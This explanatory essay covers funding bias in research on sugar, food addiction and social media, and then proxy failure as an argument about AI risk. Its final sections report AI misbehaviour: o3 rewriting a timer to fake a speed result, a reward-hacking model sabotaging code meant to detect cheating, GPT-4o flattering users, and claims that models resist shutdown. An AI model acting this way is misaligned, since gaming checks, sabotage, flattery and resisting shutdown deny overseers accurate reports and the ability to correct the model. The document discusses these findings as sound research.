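Passing the lenient test is still evidence of safety, but weaker. The result is worthless only in the last case. A reader who can't see how a company ran its trial has to guess which case applies, and knowing the sponsor helps. Once the design and data are public, the reader can check them directly, and the sponsor matters much less. The same applies to a trial funded by campaigners that finds harm.

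### The sugar industry's documents

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, commissioned nutrition scientists at Harvard to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz reconstructed the episode from archived letters in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016). The foundation paid $6,500, about $49,000 in 2016 money. It set the review's objective, supplied articles and saw drafts. In the review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, the scientists played down the evidence against sugar, blamed fat and cholesterol, and did not disclose the foundation's funding.

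Kearns and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that the foundation wrote or changed the text. The journal did not require authors to disclose conflicts of interest until 1984. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer objected in *Science* in 2018 that industry funding was normal at the time and that the documents do not reveal a conspiracy. The Harvard scientists may well have reached the same conclusion without the money, but the foundation had chosen them to write the review.

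In 2017 Kearns and colleagues described a second case, in which the trade group funded experiments on rats at the University of Birmingham. Early results suggested that sugar raised levels of an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. The group stopped the funding in 1970, and the results were never published. The Sugar Association, its successor, said the project had been late and over budget. These cases justify examining studies funded by the sugar industry closely, but they are not evidence that sugar is addictive.

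### Industry-funded and independent nutrition studies

Systematic comparisons are more informative than individual scandals. In 2007, Lesser and colleagues examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, 111 of which named their funders. Among the intervention studies, none funded entirely by industry reached an unfavorable conclusion, compared with 37% of those without industry funding.

In 2013, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues found a similar split among systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Reviewers without a food industry conflict of interest linked the drinks to weight gain in 10 of 12 conclusions, while those with a conflict called the evidence insufficient in five of six.

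The pattern is weaker across nutrition research as a whole. In *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), Chartres, Fabbri and Bero combined eight earlier comparisons. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion, but the 95% confidence interval (0.99 to 1.72) just included 1, which would mean no difference. Two other comparisons found no link between sponsorship and statistically significant results. Sponsorship may therefore affect researchers' conclusions more than their results, though two comparisons are too few to be sure.

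None of this proves that sponsors caused the differences, because a company may pay for trials of products it has good reason to think will do well.

### Disclosures in the food addiction dispute

Lustig, who discloses that he campaigns for a diagnosis of food addiction, has also written popular books against sugar. He accuses some sceptics, including a European team that studied eating and weight gain in university students, of ties to the food industry. His better objection, which doesn't depend on who funded the study, is that the team used weight gain to measure food addiction, although some people with food addiction have a normal weight.

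On the other side, Greenberg and St. Peter (2021), in *Sugars and Sweet Taste*, reject the addiction model. Greenberg is affiliated with a company, NutriSci Inc., but that does not show who paid for the review. It is a narrative review, so its authors chose which studies to discuss. They point out that restaurants don't lock away sugar packets to stop addicts from stealing them. This is a poor argument whoever paid for it, because sugar is cheap and legal, and people rarely steal to get coffee either. They are correct, however, that brain scans of blood flow cannot show which chemical messengers the brain is releasing.

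### Ties between social media companies and researchers

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or worked with their staff. They counted only ties from the previous three to five years, the period that the journals' own disclosure rules cover.

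| Type of tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records reveal a tie | 49% |

Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the rules appeared to cover. The true figures may be higher, because public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded a journal editor, when the researchers checked them against editors' CVs.

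A "tie" can be slight, however. A paper has one if any of its authors once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the new paper is about a different company's app. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, but if those authors were spread at random, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one of them (1 − 0.79³ = 51%). Long relationships were much rarer, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration.

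The finding that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer is partly an estimate. Most reviewers are anonymous, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that these reviewers had ties as often as the 82 who had let journals name them.

Papers on mental health had industry ties about as often as the whole collection. Papers on how people share misinformation had them more often, and papers on how platforms work had them less often. This fits the worry that companies steer attention toward users' behavior and away from design, but companies may instead favor scientists who already study users. The analysis didn't compare findings, so it does not show that researchers with ties report less harm from screens.

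The team disclosed its own ties, including that West was named on a small Meta grant but received no money from it. It did not release its data or main code because these would identify individual scientists. That choice is defensible, but it means outsiders cannot check which papers the team counted.

### Studying a company with the company's data

University researchers cannot run an experiment across Facebook unless Meta lets them. Meta's staff worked on the largest experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram, which found a small benefit from leaving Facebook. Collaboration with Meta therefore doesn't guarantee a result that favors the company, although such a small effect isn't very damaging to it.

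Joint studies leave researchers dependent on what the company does. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, described a dispute over another joint study. Critics argued that its results were probably due to changes Facebook made to its algorithm during the study. The researchers stood by their results but said these "might have been different" if Facebook had changed the algorithm in another way.

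### Project Mercury

Companies also study their own products and decide what to publish. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (The National, 2025) reports on a filing in which lawyers for US school districts described one such study, Project Mercury. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta ended the research without publishing it and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

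Some employees objected. Firstpost quoted one who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether a leak would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid their research, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025).

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was a pilot to test whether a new design could remove the effect of participants' expectations. He said Meta stopped because the design could not do so. In his view, the study showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

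Participants' expectations are a problem in almost every published trial of cutting down. But they are a reason to publish a result with a warning, as Meta could have done. The reported passages don't include the size of the effect or the number of participants, so the study adds little to the evidence on harm. In the filing, lawyers also accuse Meta of misleading Congress when it said it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. That accusation is harder to assess because the passages describe Facebook users in general. The lawyers who chose the quotations were also trying to win a case.

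Documents released in October 2026 are clearer about study design. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Meta researchers who complained that lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" a study of young people with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve it if it "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". They also understood that the lawyers would not approve any study that followed users over time. A study with those limits could be entirely accurate and still be unable to find lasting harm. O'Connor, a philosopher of science, co-wrote the analysis of industry ties and is a critic of the companies, but the quotations come from Meta staff.

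Meta has defended keeping its research private. A company data analyst told a Tennessee jury that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Selective quotation is a risk, but other scientists can correct it only if they can read the whole study.

### The plan to discredit Haidt

Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that the same documents show Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt. *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (Auerbach, 2026) points out that the discussion took place among Meta's researchers, not its top executives. One participant hoped the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a hostile article, but Gelman says nobody at Meta contacted him about Haidt.

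Suspicion soon fell on Haidt's existing critics. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, wrote that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape her public statements. The blogger Nick Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, reported finding no direct reference to Odgers in the released notes. He argues that Meta may have tried to turn academics against Haidt and that Haidt's research may also be weak. Odgers's main objections are that most of the evidence is correlational and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more. Readers can check both objections against the published studies, regardless of who funds her work.

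### Interests on the other side

People who warn of harm can also profit from their warnings. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* became a number one bestseller. Grimes and Ohakpougwu record that he was already warning the US Senate about social media in May 2022, almost two years before the book came out, so its royalties can't explain how he came to hold his view. They could still make the view harder to give up.

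Treatment programs gain customers when more people believe they are addicted, and some leading advocates of the food addiction diagnosis run or work in such programs. Lustig hopes that a diagnostic code will lead insurers to pay for treatment. That would also benefit the makers of appetite drugs, who could sell to a new group of patients. In the social media trials, lawyers on both sides can pay expert witnesses. They can choose experts who already agree with them, so the fee need not change anyone's opinion. As a result, jurors may hear from confident experts on both sides but from few of the researchers who are unsure.

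### Pressure from officials

In April 2025 Kevin Hall, who led the hospital trial of ultra-processed food, took early retirement from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) after 21 years. He said officials had censored the reporting of his milkshake experiment, which had found no clear average rise in dopamine, because the results did not fully support their views on food addiction. He said they had refused to let him speak freely to a *New York Times* reporter and had edited his written answers. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had blamed food companies for making addictive products.

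The health department called the censorship charge "a deliberate distortion of the facts" and said that NIH scientists still answered questions in writing or by other means. Hall and the department disagree about whether officials changed his answers. The milkshake paper was published in a journal, so the dispute is over what the public heard about it. The result suited food companies, so they had no obvious reason to want Hall to leave quietly over it, and watching only for industry influence would have missed the problem.

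Politicians have also pressured technology researchers. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), the researcher danah boyd recalls giving Richard Blumenthal, then a state attorney general, a review of the risks children face online. By boyd's account, Blumenthal disliked the findings and told boyd to find different data.

### What a reader can check

**Preregistration** means researchers file their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and see whether the main outcome changed. Preregistration also leaves a record of studies that are never published. But a company can preregister a study that is too short to find harm, so readers still need to check the plan itself.

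Open data lets opponents test each other's analytical choices. Jean Twenge could show how much the Oxford result depended on including television because both sides used surveys that other researchers could obtain. When data can't be released for privacy reasons, an outside team can sometimes repeat the analysis under supervision.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree before a study begins on its design and on what each possible result would mean. The two teams that analyzed the Czech data on violent games did not settle the meaning of the results beforehand, and were still arguing over it after both had published. Supporters and critics of the food addiction concept could agree now on a feeding trial and on the result that would count against each side.

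Many authors leave ties to industry out of their papers, so it is worth checking their CVs and earlier papers, which may list funding. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) quotes Bak-Coleman's proposal that journals audit all the social media research they have published and correct the record where authors broke disclosure rules.

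Independent access to data matters most in screen-time research, because the companies hold the best data. Readers can ask whether the company had to approve the research question and whether it could have blocked publication. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study certain risks, without the platform choosing the question.

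## What the evidence means for arguments about artificial intelligence

Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the human taste for ice cream as a warning about AI. The best-known version of this argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that people can't predict from an AI system's training what goals it will pursue once it is powerful, and that a powerful system with the wrong goals would probably kill everyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would die "as a side effect" while the system used the world's resources for its own ends.

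Natural selection favored people who liked food rich in energy. An alien who knew this might have guessed that humans would enjoy something fatty, sweet and salty, such as bear fat with honey and salt. Yudkowsky doubts that the alien would have guessed ice cream, which people like frozen but not melted. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson summarizes the argument and adds sucralose (a calorie-free sweetener) and sex with contraception as preferences that would have been hard to predict.

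John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a general theory of such cases in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. A proxy is a measure or drive that stands in for a goal. Once something optimizes the proxy by rewarding or selecting whatever scores well on it, the proxy tends to diverge from the goal. They call this proxy failure. In 1902, for example, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying one cent per tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward.

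Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- Evolution gave humans drives that stood in for reproduction.
- In new conditions, people can satisfy those drives without reproducing.
- Optimizers such as companies widen the gap.
- AI systems that people train will show the same pattern.

### Reproduction, health and considered wishes

Whether a drive has failed depends on the goal it is judged against. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, Pernu points out that addiction is a success "from the perspective of the dopamine system". A human drive can be judged against at least three separate goals: reproductive fitness, health, and what the person wants on reflection.

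| Case | Reproduction | Health | What the person wants on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | Missed | Usually no worse, often better | Usually achieved |
| A drink with artificial sweetener | Little affected | Disputed | Usually achieved |
| The ultra-processed diet in Kevin Hall's hospital trial | Not measured | Worse, if the weight gain continued | Not measured |
| Five hours of videos that the viewer regrets | Unknown | Little affected on average | Missed |

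Some economists would remove the last column. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts choose their drugs and therefore prefer them. John and colleagues object that this rules out proxy failure by assumption.

Contraception is the clearest evidence that a drive can persist without leading to reproduction. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put worldwide fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries below the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Yet most people who use contraception are getting what they want. John and colleagues describe something similar with aspartame, which binds to the tongue's sweetness receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. People buy it because it provides sweetness without the calories that usually come with it. They call this "proxy appropriation", in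 which a failure at a lower level serves a higher-level goal, here a person's conscious wish to eat less sugar.

Low fertility therefore doesn't show that companies control people. Demographers estimate that white American women had about seven children each in 1800 and fewer than four in 1900, before television or the contraceptive pill. Some people today have fewer children than they would like, but they often blame money. In a UN Population Fund survey of 14 countries, published in 2025, 39% of people said their finances had limited, or would limit, the size of their family. Phones could still play a part, for example if people who spend their evenings online meet fewer partners. To show this, researchers would have to rule out other causes, as they must with teenage depression.

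Small effects on well-being also do not refute the claim about fitness. The researchers who paid people to leave Facebook measured their mood, not how many children they later had. Natural selection favors contentment only where it leads to more descendants, so a population could stay as happy as before while it died out.

In the analogy with AI, developers correspond to evolution and the AI system to people. Asking whether ice cream makes people unhappy is like asking whether an AI system would be content with its own behavior. It might be content and still be dangerous to its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares need only a case in which selection for one thing produced creatures that pursue another, and contraception is such a case. They therefore don't need to show that anyone is addicted to food or harmed by a phone.

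### When optimizing a proxy backfires

A proxy can fall short of a goal without working against it. Suppose that, across many options, a proxy and a goal are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and that they correlate at r = 0.5. With both measured in standard deviations from the average,

expected goal = r × proxy

An option that scores 4 on the proxy, as about one in 32,000 does, has an expected score of 2 on the goal. Choosing directly by the goal might have found an option that scored 4 on it, so relying on the proxy loses about half of the possible gain. The goal score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87 around that expected value, but the chance that it is below average is only about 1%. Choosing an option that scores 6 on the proxy would increase the expected shortfall, compared with choosing by the goal, from 2 to 3, but it would also raise the expected goal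 score from 2 to 3.

For more optimization to make things worse, there must be a further cause. One possibility is that the proxy and other valuable things compete for the same resources. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, such as happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. The budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

where x is happiness and y is beauty, so each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose that only happiness can be measured, and that someone who starts with 3 of each maximizes it.

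| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

From the second row on, the whole budget is in use, so each gain in happiness means losing some beauty. The last 0.25 of happiness means losing 2 units of beauty. But someone who started with only 2 of each, for a total of 4, would finish slightly better off at 4.25.

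Neth generalizes from this. Suppose the proxy leaves out something valuable, and losing all of it would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Then maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. The result describes only the end point of optimization, so it can't show how soon the decline begins. It also assumes that nobody stops the optimization early.

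A day has a fixed number of hours, so time spent watching videos can't be spent sleeping or seeing friends. If an app maximized viewing time and nothing restrained it, its users would eventually lose most of the other things they value. The small average effects in the experiments suggest most users are far from that point, although a few may be close.

Optimization can also backfire when it creates harmful options. Hardly anyone in Hanoi had a reason to breed rats until the government paid for tails. When the program ended, people released the now-worthless rats they had bred, and the rat population surged. John and colleagues suspect that such options are more common in complex systems, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

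The reply to the commentaries distinguishes a proxy that was poor to begin with from one that gets worse because something optimizes it. Relying more on a poor proxy may still help, but relying more on one that is getting worse usually adds to the damage. Human appetites seem to involve both problems. A taste for sugar became a worse guide to health as sugar became cheap, even where no company had designed anything to exploit that taste. A snack company that tests hundreds of recipes and keeps the one people eat most of could make the taste an even worse guide.

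### Is evolution a good model for training?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks people should stop using evolution to predict how AI will behave. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but also denies that human indifference to reproduction is evidence about AI.

Those who use the analogy worry that a system trained in one setting will behave differently in another. Pope replies that each human brain starts afresh and learns from the rewards of its own lifetime, so modern people were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a city. A child who learns to love ice cream today and one who learned to love honey 50,000 years ago are the results of separate training runs.

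Evolution also shapes behavior less directly than AI training does. By Pope's estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In AI training, developers adjust the system itself at every step. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, from which other carmakers can learn only to avoid landmines.

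Another objection is that ancestral humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it. AI systems, by contrast, learn about human values from their training text, according to a summary of Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Other critics compare AI training to dog breeding, in which people choose the animals' surroundings and which traits to reward. Most breeds are friendly to humans, though the breeders were always much cleverer than the dogs.

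Defenders of the analogy think Pope's standard is too strict. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that it would rule out almost every argument from similar cases, because the mechanisms always differ somewhat. The pessimist in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* points out that evolution is the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. He accepts that training differs from natural selection but thinks the lesson is the same. Supporting that conclusion requires an argument for each difference, since some of them may affect the lesson.

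Pope is right that ice cream is a poor example of behavior that changes after training. It is more useful as a warning about badly chosen rewards. Children's brains reward sweetness because of genes that spread when sugar was scarce. The equivalent in AI is the reward that developers choose. If that reward is a poor stand-in for what they want, a system can learn from it perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

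Pope's point about concepts is only partly reassuring. Many people now understand reproductive fitness, and hardly any try to maximize it. However, humans discovered the concept long after their drives had evolved, while an AI system can learn what its developers value before they finish training it. This gives developers an opportunity that didn't exist in human evolution, though they may not succeed in using it.

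### Do companies give a lower bound?

Food and social media companies are more relevant to a different worry, that an AI system could exploit people more effectively than any of these companies has. Here the optimization targets people, so evidence about the companies' products is directly relevant.

John and colleagues think companies already do this to some extent. In their account, companies that use addictive behavior in their marketing are exploiting the brain's own proxies for profit. Sacco, another commentator, writes of "super-addictive goods" that take advantage of dopamine-based learning. But the evidence that products hijack the dopamine system comes mainly from drugs. Hall's trial is better evidence, because people ate more on the ultra-processed diet without finding it significantly more pleasant.

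Competition, law and wary customers all restrain companies. A business that makes its customers miserable may lose them to a rival, and governments ban some products and tax others. The argument is that if companies can influence people this much despite such restraints, a stronger optimizer without those limits could influence them at least as much.

What companies have already achieved by optimizing their products is a lower bound on what optimization can do, but that bound is lower than total consumption suggests. Suppose people spend two hours a day on an app and would spend 90 minutes on a plain version that showed their friends' posts in order. The app's design then accounts for only 30 minutes, and only those minutes are evidence of what optimization can do. For the effect on average well-being, the bound from the Facebook experiment is close to zero.

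Competition is also an unreliable restraint. John and colleagues observe that a company whose internal targets stray too far from profit may go bankrupt, so markets limit proxy failure within companies. They contrast this with a story, probably untrue, about a Soviet factory that made millions of useless nails when it was rewarded for their number and one enormous nail when it was rewarded for weight. But the threat of bankruptcy only discourages targets that are unprofitable. If longer viewing brings in more advertising revenue, an app that encourages people to go to bed may lose to one that doesn't.

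The evidence from companies doesn't set an upper limit on how much influence a much stronger optimizer could have either. Such an optimizer might gain little more viewing time or calorie consumption, since both have natural limits, or it might find a kind of influence that no company has tried, such as persuasion tailored to one person over several years. Studies of snacks and online feeds can't show which is more likely.

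### Proxy failure in trained models

Developers can observe proxy failure directly in the systems they train, whether or not evolution is a good analogy. Neth cites Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 trained language models to earn high scores from a second model that imitated a judge's preferences. As optimization continued, the scores kept rising, but the judge's ratings of the answers rose at first and then fell.

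A similar problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. This is the closest parallel to the complaint about social media, because OpenAI used ratings of what people liked at that moment as a proxy for what would help them.

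AI systems can also reward hack, which means they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but instead rewrote the timer to always show a fast result. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR noted that o3 could often see how the research tasks were scored, which makes cheating easier.

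In their commentary on the article by John and colleagues, Ullman and Bridgers argue that people often give a machine a different goal from the one they intend without realizing it. Most machines optimize the formula they are given and don't infer its purpose the way another engineer would. This fits many older cases, but it can't fully explain o3's behavior. METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. It could represent the intended goal, as Pope would expect, but it still pursued the score.

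In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic tested whether cheating leads to other misbehavior. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. In another version of the experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

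People reasoning from the human analogy would not have predicted that a change in instructions could make so much difference. That favors Pope's advice to study the systems themselves. The experiments also support the narrower claim that trained systems exploit proxies, and Yudkowsky and Soares can cite this evidence without relying on the ice cream analogy. Their prediction that everyone would die depends on much more, including that a system is powerful enough to act on its aims and that people fail to correct it in time.

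The simplest remedy Neth considers is to stop optimizing when things get worse, even if nobody can measure by how much. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because the flattery was obvious. A system that hid its failures, or cheated only where nobody looked, would be harder to catch. The remedy also works only if people can switch the system off. Neth, writing in 2026, mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.
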